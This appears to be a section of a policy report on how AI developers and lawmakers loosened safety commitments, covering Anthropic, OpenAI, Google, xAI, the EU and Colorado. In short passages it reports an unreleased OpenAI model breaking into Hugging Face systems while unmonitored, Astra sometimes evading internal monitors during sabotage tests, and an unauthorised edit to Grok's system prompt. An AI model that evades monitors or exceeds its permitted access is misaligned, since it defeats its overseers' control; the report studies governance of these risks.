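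The Trust's own powers can change too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three original ways to amend them. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. As a failsafe for investors, a supermajority of stockholders could also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment more important. Anthropic kept the trust agreement private, so in October 2026 outsiders such as loops could only presume that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust.

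The stock listing of November 2026 gave Anthropic's seven co-founders joint control of a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, though not on the directors whom the Trust elects. Employees received a class of stock that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, outside investors can no longer override the Trust against the founders' wishes, which protects it from shareholders who want faster profits. But the trustees now depend on the restraint of the people who run the company, and on employees who may or may not side with them.

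The founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's relative power should eventually grow. The listing did not change the procedure for amending the safety policy, in which the Trust still has an advisory role.

### The promise of 2023 and its exceptions

The original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which required a set of protections. ASL-3, for example, came to cover models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised to have the required protections ready before it trained or released a model that needed them, and to pause if its models improved faster than its protections.

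The 2023 policy had one exception based on the actions of other developers. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer promised to consult governments first. An ordinary commercial rival could trigger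 this clause, and Anthropic would decide whether one had. The company's changelog describes version 2.0 under eleven headings, none of which mentions the clause.

Anthropic was more open about its own lapses. In a log of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the 2023 text. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without the policy amendment that this arguably required. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests could not show that a model was below the threshold by the policy's sixfold safety margin.

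Version 2.0 permitted much of this. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with rough estimates. Anthropic's reasons were that hurrying made the tests worse and that nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence. Anthropic might well have accepted those reasons when it wrote the 2023 policy. But a three-day overrun does not by itself justify three extra months, and relaxing a rule after an annual review finds a lapse can teach staff that deadlines are negotiable.

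Version 2.0 also removed the requirement that the board approve the tests in advance, because Anthropic's best tests changed too often. Instead, Anthropic asked for an argument that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. This probably improved the testing, but it also left more to the judgement of the executives who received the argument.

In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. Anthropic said in the policy's changelog that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The company mentioned the new promise in its online log, but not the commitment it had dropped.

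### A security requirement narrowed eight days before a launch

The ASL-3 security standard was meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Version 2.1 of the policy explicitly excluded only one group of insiders from the threats the standard had to stop, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a capable foreign government. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

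Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened its requirements at the last minute.

Anthropic had made the change openly, publishing a redline and an explanation. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that only a small number of employees might be able to steal the weights, so excluding them made little difference to the risk.

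That argument is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who stole the weights and put them online could give everybody an unguarded model. Anthropic could reply that such a leak was very unlikely and that no company had a good defence against its most trusted engineers. But the same facts were available when it wrote the stricter text, and when it explained the change, it did not identify a discovery that had altered the assessment.

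A waiting period might have mattered here. With a thirty-day wait, version 2.2 would have taken effect on 13 June, about three weeks after the launch. This would have caused Anthropic no difficulty if it already met the old standard. Otherwise, it would have had to improve its security, postpone the launch, sign a waiver or interpret the old wording in a way that allowed the launch. Employees and outsiders would have learned more from any of these than they did from an edited footnote. The wait would not have settled whether protection against insiders was worthwhile, but people could have argued about that before the launch.

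### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that commitment nine months later.

By then Anthropic's models were getting close to some thresholds. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The promise to pause was therefore not yet delaying a launch, but Anthropic had left the safeguards for the levels at which it might do so largely undefined.

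Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For models that automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on developers' own chief executives. Anthropic's own commitments are more modest: ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and tests of how its models behave. The industry recommendation covers the insiders Anthropic excluded from its security standard in 2025, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

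Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead |
| All its leading competitors can make such an argument | Match their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
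| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes a race, when a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice. The commitments in the first two rows apply only to models that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon would not trigger them unless it also crossed that threshold.

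Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

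This gives the Trust a veto, which it does not have over amendments. But the board could remove that veto after only consulting the Trust, so the arrangement has the same weakness as Israel's law on Jerusalem.

### Four revisions in under five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. On 2 April, version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. It also clarified the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic had described as squeezing two years of progress into one. Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought it might. Doubling the pace is harder because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

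In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3, or ninefold. Making two years of such progress in one year would mean an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

Later in April, version 3.2 gave the Trust's trustees the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

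Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and adjusted the research threshold again. If AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, tools that keep it at the usual pace have doubled its speed. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, which is meant to detect self-reinforcing acceleration. This definition is defensible, but it means the remaining commitments to delay may apply later than some readers of version 3.0 expected.

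Under the same revision, Anthropic no longer has to give an unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. In exchange, it now tells readers of the public version whenever it has removed something.

Some of these revisions loosened the policy and others tightened it, and most were small. But their pace shows that the procedure did little to slow the company down. The board approved versions 3.2 and 3.3 each within 27 days of the previous version, whereas the original text had lasted 13 months. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

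### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world could be less safe than if nobody had stopped. The careless companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

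In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. Its thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

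Anthropic says it could have solved this problem by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. Instead, it rewrote the policy openly. This was more honest than quietly reinterpreting the old promise, and it let critics see exactly what the new version removed.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also defended the rewrite by arguing that the old policy created perverse incentives. Suppose the evidence leaves a company's staff evenly divided over whether a model has crossed a threshold. They can easily say that it has if the consequence is a longer report, but if the consequence is a six-month halt, everybody whose work depends on the next model has a reason to call the evidence inconclusive. A milder consequence may therefore produce a more honest assessment. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, only partly accepted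 the case for the rewrite.

A company could solve the incentive problem without dropping the consequence by letting an outside laboratory, which would lose nothing from a pause, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually judge developers' safety arguments. It would be hard to find an outsider with enough expertise and access, and a mistaken decision could be expensive, but the company could keep its promise firm and still get a frank assessment.

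The collective-action argument also explains less than it seems to, because since 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival acted dangerously. The company could have kept its promise and used this escape clause if that happened. It would then have had to say publicly which rival had triggered the clause and why. The stronger reason for a rewrite is that some of the higher requirements might have been impossible to meet whatever rivals did.

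### The argument against

Critics including Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, and Mowshowitz object that people relied on Anthropic's promise, and that the company changed it when it began to limit what the company could do. A company gives up little by promising to stop while its models are weak. People trust the promise because they expect the company to keep it later, when stopping would require a large sacrifice.

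There is some evidence that people do rely on such commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice (Amodei, 2026). He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that rivals will copy the practice. He doesn't say how many joined because of the promise to pause. But an engineer who joined for that reason in 2023 had worked there for more than two years by the time Anthropic dropped the promise, and cannot take that work back.

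Anthropic answers that it always intended the policy to be a "living document", and anyone could read in the 2023 text that the board was able to amend it. That gave readers good reason to expect new tests and thresholds, but less reason to expect the central promise to go, especially while Anthropic was still describing the whole policy as that promise. The board uses the same amendment procedure to correct a footnote and to remove the commitment on which the rest of the policy depends.

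Whether the change eroded the policy or corrected it depends on what the promise was for. If Anthropic wanted to start an industry-wide practice and bring governments in, it had learned by 2026 that this had only partly worked, and it might reasonably have changed course. If it wanted to prevent itself from building something it could not control, rivals' behaviour was a poor reason to drop the promise. Anthropic's account supports the first reading. The company says it foresaw in 2023 that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

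But that account comes from the people who wanted the change. The 2023 text is better evidence, and it supports the critics more. In writing it, Anthropic considered how to respond to reckless competitors and decided to make an exception only in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments. Competition was already intense, so Anthropic can't have overlooked it.

### A delay that no rule required

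On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei appeared at Nasdaq's offices for the stock listing, Anthropic announced that it would slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

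In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. This differs from a delay in training, which would still let a company release models it has already trained. During a pause in releases, a company can keep training more powerful models and using them internally.

Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. He still thinks a general halt to AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the field must slow down enough to get through a dangerous period. The delay is evidence against the critics' simplest argument, that a company that drops its promise to pause will never pause. It also surprised some close observers, including Mowshowitz, who had concluded from the stock-market filing a month earlier that Anthropic would not slow down on its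 own.

Because the delay was voluntary rather than promised, Anthropic chose when to begin, how long to wait and what would count as enough progress, and it can change its mind about all three. Outside pressure may have influenced the decision, although Amodei described it as proactive. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. If pressure played a part, the delay may depend on the critics' continued attention.

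Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors expected a six-week pause to ruin the company. A short pause may harm an AI developer less than people inside it fear, at least if the company has a strong market position.

Amodei also proposed that all AI developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more powerful model before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic will try a shorter, 14-day version itself.

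The 14-day wait applies to using models, not to changing rules. Anthropic wrote version 3.4 of its safety policy months before the trial and included no such wait, so the policy's amendment clause would not require the board to approve shortening the wait. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time.

### What the approvers did

Anthropic's procedure required several people to agree, and they agreed to remove the policy's central promise. Requiring several approvers therefore does not guarantee that an important commitment will stay in place. A single case can't show how often such approval fails, or what would have happened without it.

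Any successes would be hard to see. The board may have rejected proposals to weaken the policy, or the chief executive may have dropped some because he expected the directors to object. The published versions would not show these proposals, just as Sweden's voting record does not show amendments that nobody dared to introduce. The Trust may also have improved version 3.0 in private. Two months later, somebody persuaded the company to give the Trust more power.

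More independent approvers might also have approved version 3.0, perhaps after insisting that Anthropic keep a firmer commitment for the most dangerous models. The existing approvers had obvious weaknesses: two founders made the proposals, the Trust could only advise, and it had not filled all its seats on the board. But GovAI, which does not answer to Anthropic's founders, found part of the case for the rewrite convincing.

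A waiting period would probably have made more difference in May 2025 than in February 2026. The security change came just before a launch, so a delay would have separated the decision from the deadline. The reasons for version 3.0 had built up over two years and would have been just as strong a month later. A delay could still have given employees and outside researchers time to respond to a draft, and they might have pointed out that the 2024 escape clause already covered reckless rivals.

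Anthropic could make its record more informative without changing who approves what. With each revision, it could publish the Trust's advice and the number of directors who voted against the change. Once a year, it could also report how many proposals the board had rejected or sent back. Outsiders could then tell whether the board examines each change or simply approves it.

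## Other AI rules that were loosened: OpenAI, Google, xAI, the European Union and Colorado

Between February 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI loosened rules they had written for themselves, and lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado loosened AI laws before their main duties took effect. Google's management could act alone, while the EU needed its parliament and most of its 27 governments to agree. Requiring more approvers gave the public months of warning and led to some concessions, but did not preserve the original duties.

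### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced these scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

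Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so this change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI made a bigger change to how it judges the safeguards. It used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, and it now assesses each safeguard separately. OpenAI called the old method flawed, with some reason, since a model that refuses to answer a test may still answer somebody who knows how to trick it. But the company has more discretion in judging whether safeguards are sufficient than it had when it relied on a test score.

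Version 2 also added an escape clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

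Suppose OpenAI requires six equally useful safeguards for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, and a rival releases a similar model with two. OpenAI could then drop to three, and if the rival dropped to one, OpenAI could drop to two. The clause would not let OpenAI use fewer safeguards than the rival, and if every developer had the same clause, none could use it to be the first to cut safeguards. But a single careless developer without such a clause could allow all the others to cut theirs. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk would rise, and it can easily argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk when attackers already have one.

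OpenAI disclosed the clause in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. Other experts praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to models that evade safeguards.

They also disagreed about persuasion, which OpenAI no longer tests for before a release. It relies instead on usage rules and on monitoring for influence campaigns. One safety researcher thought this reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure in advance. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing it. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation.

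Only one person has to approve a change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and can do so without the group. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but a change stands unless the directors act. The framework sets no waiting period in which they could act before a change takes effect.

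Version 2 also dropped three requirements from the procedure for amending the framework. Under the 2023 version, a team that wanted a change had to submit the evidence for and against it, the board had to be sent documents without asking for them, and leadership had to consult the board before appointing the advisory group.

### The Critical threshold and Astra

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives its reasons. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

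OpenAI had another reason for caution. During a recent test, a different unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and nobody had been monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

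According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, but judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

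Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. In tests, it respected security restrictions better than its predecessor did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that when testers asked Astra to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, which were part of the safeguards that justified the release.

The 2025 revision had made one part of this threshold stricter. The 2023 text described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", whereas version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", a level a model will reach sooner. Under both versions, a model can also cross the threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, so Astra might have crossed the old threshold too.

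OpenAI still had a good deal of freedom in applying the rule. Version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August, OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new controls and paused the rest. That fits the text if the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards and controls. But version 2 sets out required security practices only for High models, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the new controls were strict enough for a Critical model.

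There is no sign that OpenAI used its clause about rivals. The clause requires a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra contain none. In them, OpenAI justifies the release by the strength of its own safeguards.

The clause may be changed or dropped, because OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to do this before any model became Critical. A Critical model is now on sale, which gives OpenAI a stronger commercial interest in how it rewrites the rules. It is also unclear who will prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

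### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. In the new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law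 and human rights.

Google had no published procedure for changing the pledge and gave no public notice. The employees whose protest had led to the pledge had no formal say in the change. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Google and three other AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. The old pledge would not necessarily have ruled out Google's contract, since Google had said in 2018 that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

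Google already faced questions about military work when it made the pledge in 2018, though its leaders could argue that the world had since become more dangerous. The pledge was easier to check than the new text, under which critics of a Google weapon would have to argue about whether the oversight was "appropriate".

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's existing review process for such changes.

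xAI promised additional checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and to set up a team that would monitor the bot's answers around the clock. This is the clearest case of multi-party approval for a rule inside an AI system. The May incident shows why the approval has to be built into the software. If one employee has the technical ability to change a live prompt, a policy that requires a second person depends on that employee's willingness to follow it.

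The promise did not prevent a worse incident in July. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had complained publicly about Grok's political answers, and the company added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the instruction and apologised. It mainly blamed a software update that had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

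xAI's apology described a technical fault rather than a failure of review, so outsiders cannot tell whether a second person had checked the update. A reviewer might have approved it anyway. Tsebelis's absorption rule implies that a reviewer who shares the owner's wish for a bolder chatbot adds no protection against that wish. The danger was also hard to see from the wording, because an instruction to be frank can look harmless until a model applies it to thousands of hostile posts. A reviewer would have needed to see how Grok answered a sample of those posts under the new instructions.

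Publishing the prompts helped because it let readers find the line about politically incorrect claims and ask xAI about it. But they found it after the company had put it into use.

### Laws that changed before they applied

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and gave companies until 2 August 2026 to meet most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies must assess these systems' risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and negotiators for the parliament and the member states agreed on one in May 2026. Under the agreement, the duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

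Supporters of the delay had a strong practical argument. The Act relies on technical standards to specify how companies can meet its general requirements, and the bodies writing them were badly behind schedule. Several governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law. A company that spent heavily on a compliance system in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standards arrived. Critics replied that people would go without protection for at least 16 more months, and that companies had learned they could get more time by not being ready.

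Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in 2024, covered similar decisions. Duball explains in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that a new bill, SB 189, removes the original law's duty of care and its requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. It instead requires companies to disclose information such as the intended and harmful uses of their systems. People can still ask to see and correct their data, and in some cases ask for a human to review a decision against them. The start date, which lawmakers had already moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026, became 1 January 2027.

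Governor Jared Polis wanted to reduce the law's cost to the state and its economy. The head of the Colorado Technology Association called the new version more workable for startups, small businesses and employers. Under the original law, for example, a firm with a hundred employees that bought software to sort job applications would have had to assess the risks of a system it had not built and might not understand. That is a good reason to move duties from the buyer to the developer, but a weaker reason to remove them from both.

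Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's author, also led the work on its replacement. He told Colorado Public Radio that the new bill was less comprehensive and that he was "not happy with that", although he added that a result nobody likes can be a good sign. His view matters because the test for telling correction from erosion is whether a rule's makers would accept the change. He accepted this one as a compromise, without agreeing that it improved the law.

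Present bias is one possible explanation for why both laws changed so early. An impatient company may accept a costly duty that starts in a year, but when the year is over, it would like to postpone the duty for another year because the cost is now immediate. A distant start date can therefore make a strict law easier to pass but also make lawmakers more likely to delay it.

The missing European standards suggest a different explanation, since even a patient lawmaker might postpone a duty that nobody knows how to meet. The Colorado case is harder to judge. Its lawmakers removed the main duties before any company had tried to comply, so neither side could measure the burden or the benefit.

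### The five cases compared

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI | European Union | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule said | Release only models with medium risk or less after safeguards | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted norms | Review every change to Grok's instructions | Meet duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 | Manage risks and assess impacts from February 2026 |
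| Who had to approve a change | Chief executive or a delegate; the board could reverse it | Google's management | A reviewer, whom somebody bypassed in May | Parliament and a large majority of governments | Both houses and the governor |
| Public notice | None | None | None | Almost six months from proposal to agreement | About a year of debate |
| Pressure beforehand | Faster releases and more rivals | Competition between countries | Unknown in May; the owner's complaints in July | Late standards and business lobbying | Business lobbying and federal hostility to state AI laws |
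| Reason given | Old tests were flawed; rivals might lack safeguards | Democracies should lead in AI | Unauthorised edit in May; faulty update in July | Companies needed standards first | The law would harm the economy |
| What happened next | Delayed and then released its first Critical model | Won a military contract | Promised more checks in May; deleted an instruction in July | Duties wait until December 2027 or August 2028 | Narrower law due in January 2027 |

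The five cases differ most in how much notice the public got. None of the three companies published its change in advance, so critics could respond only to a finished decision. In the European Union and Colorado, objectors could read a draft and lobby the lawmakers who would vote on it. Finding a majority took months, which gave objectors time to do this without a special waiting period.

The pressure to loosen these rules varied less than the procedures for doing so. OpenAI worried about other developers, Google about other countries, and European governments about falling behind the United States and China. Polis's working group, which helped write SB 189, aimed to ensure that Colorado was "not left on an island". When every approver fears losing business to outside competitors, adding more approvers adds little disagreement about whether to loosen the rules. This may be why the EU also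 decided to loosen its rules, even though far more parties could block a change there than at OpenAI.

Changing the advisers can have a similar effect. Colorado's original law set up a task force to review it, with members from different interest groups. After attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, Polis replaced the task force with his own working group. The formal approvers stayed the same, but they would vote on text drafted by people the governor had chosen.

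Colorado's SB 189 applies to systems that "materially influence" an important decision, and the state's attorney general must define that phrase. A narrow definition might exclude software that ranks 500 job applicants for a manager who reads only the top 20, because the manager makes the final choice. The attorney general could therefore loosen or tighten the law considerably without another vote in the legislature.

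### When friction stopped or softened a change

Colorado's legislative procedure prevented changes to the duties in its AI Act for a year. In 2025, lawmakers tried to amend the Act in their regular session and failed. Governor Polis called a special session, where they again failed to agree on new duties and only postponed the Act by five months. In both sessions, a majority probably wanted some change but couldn't agree on which one.

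Blocking amendments to Colorado's AI law protected less than it seems, because the law had not started to apply. People who blocked an amendment kept the law's text, but not the benefits they would have had during the argument if the law had already been in force. Postponing the law gave companies the same immediate relief as repealing it, and needed much less agreement.

In the EU, Parliament and the member states had to approve the Commission's proposal, and they softened it but did not stop it. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, up to a final deadline, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. The Commission had also proposed that companies no longer register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. The final agreement kept the duty to register, so outsiders can still see which companies have exempted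 themselves. It also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Opponents of a weaker law could win these concessions because the original duties would have taken effect in August if the talks had failed.

The US Senate rejected a much larger loosening. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most state AI laws for ten years. The bill also covered taxes and health care. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to the AI provision. On 1 July the Senate voted on it separately and removed it by 99 votes to 1.

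A second approver made a difference here for reasons the other cases lacked. Senators answer to whole states, many of which had AI laws they wanted to keep. The senators also had time to hear objections after the House vote. They could vote on the provision by itself, so those who supported the rest of the budget did not have to accept it. Germany's parliament had no such choice when it loosened the debt brake.

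The Trump administration then tried to weaken state AI laws without going through the Senate, by setting up a Department of Justice task force to challenge them in court. When xAI sued over Colorado's original act, the department joined the case and objected to the act's language on algorithmic discrimination. SB 189 removed the law's references to algorithmic discrimination.

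## What amendment procedures for AI rules require now, and how stronger ones would work

California and the European Union both regulate how AI developers revise their safety frameworks, but neither requires a developer to wait or get anyone else's consent before loosening a commitment. Most of the duties they impose begin after the change, when the developer must publish or submit the new text. Several proposals would add checks before a change takes effect. These are hard to design because they must stop a company from weakening a safety commitment just to meet a launch date, but still let it replace a broken test.

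### What the law demands

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. These developers are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days.

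Suppose this law covered the developer whose biological-weapons test is late. The developer could rewrite its promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the new text and its reasons four weeks later. Until then, its website might still show the stricter promise, and the revision clause leaves unclear which version binds the company. An attentive reader might notice the change sooner, because the developer would have to publish a report by launch day on the model's risks and the steps it had taken to follow its framework.

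The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. It also sets no minimum content for the justification, so a company could write one general paragraph about why it revised its framework without identifying the promises it had weakened.

California's law is stronger against workarounds. A developer must comply with its own framework, so it breaks state law if it signs a waiver that the framework does not allow. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and the law protects certain employees who report a violation. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Its requests concerned monitoring and cybersecurity.

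New York will have similar rules when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the same yearly review and the same 30-day deadline for publishing a material modification with a justification. California's approach has also inspired a framework in Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026).

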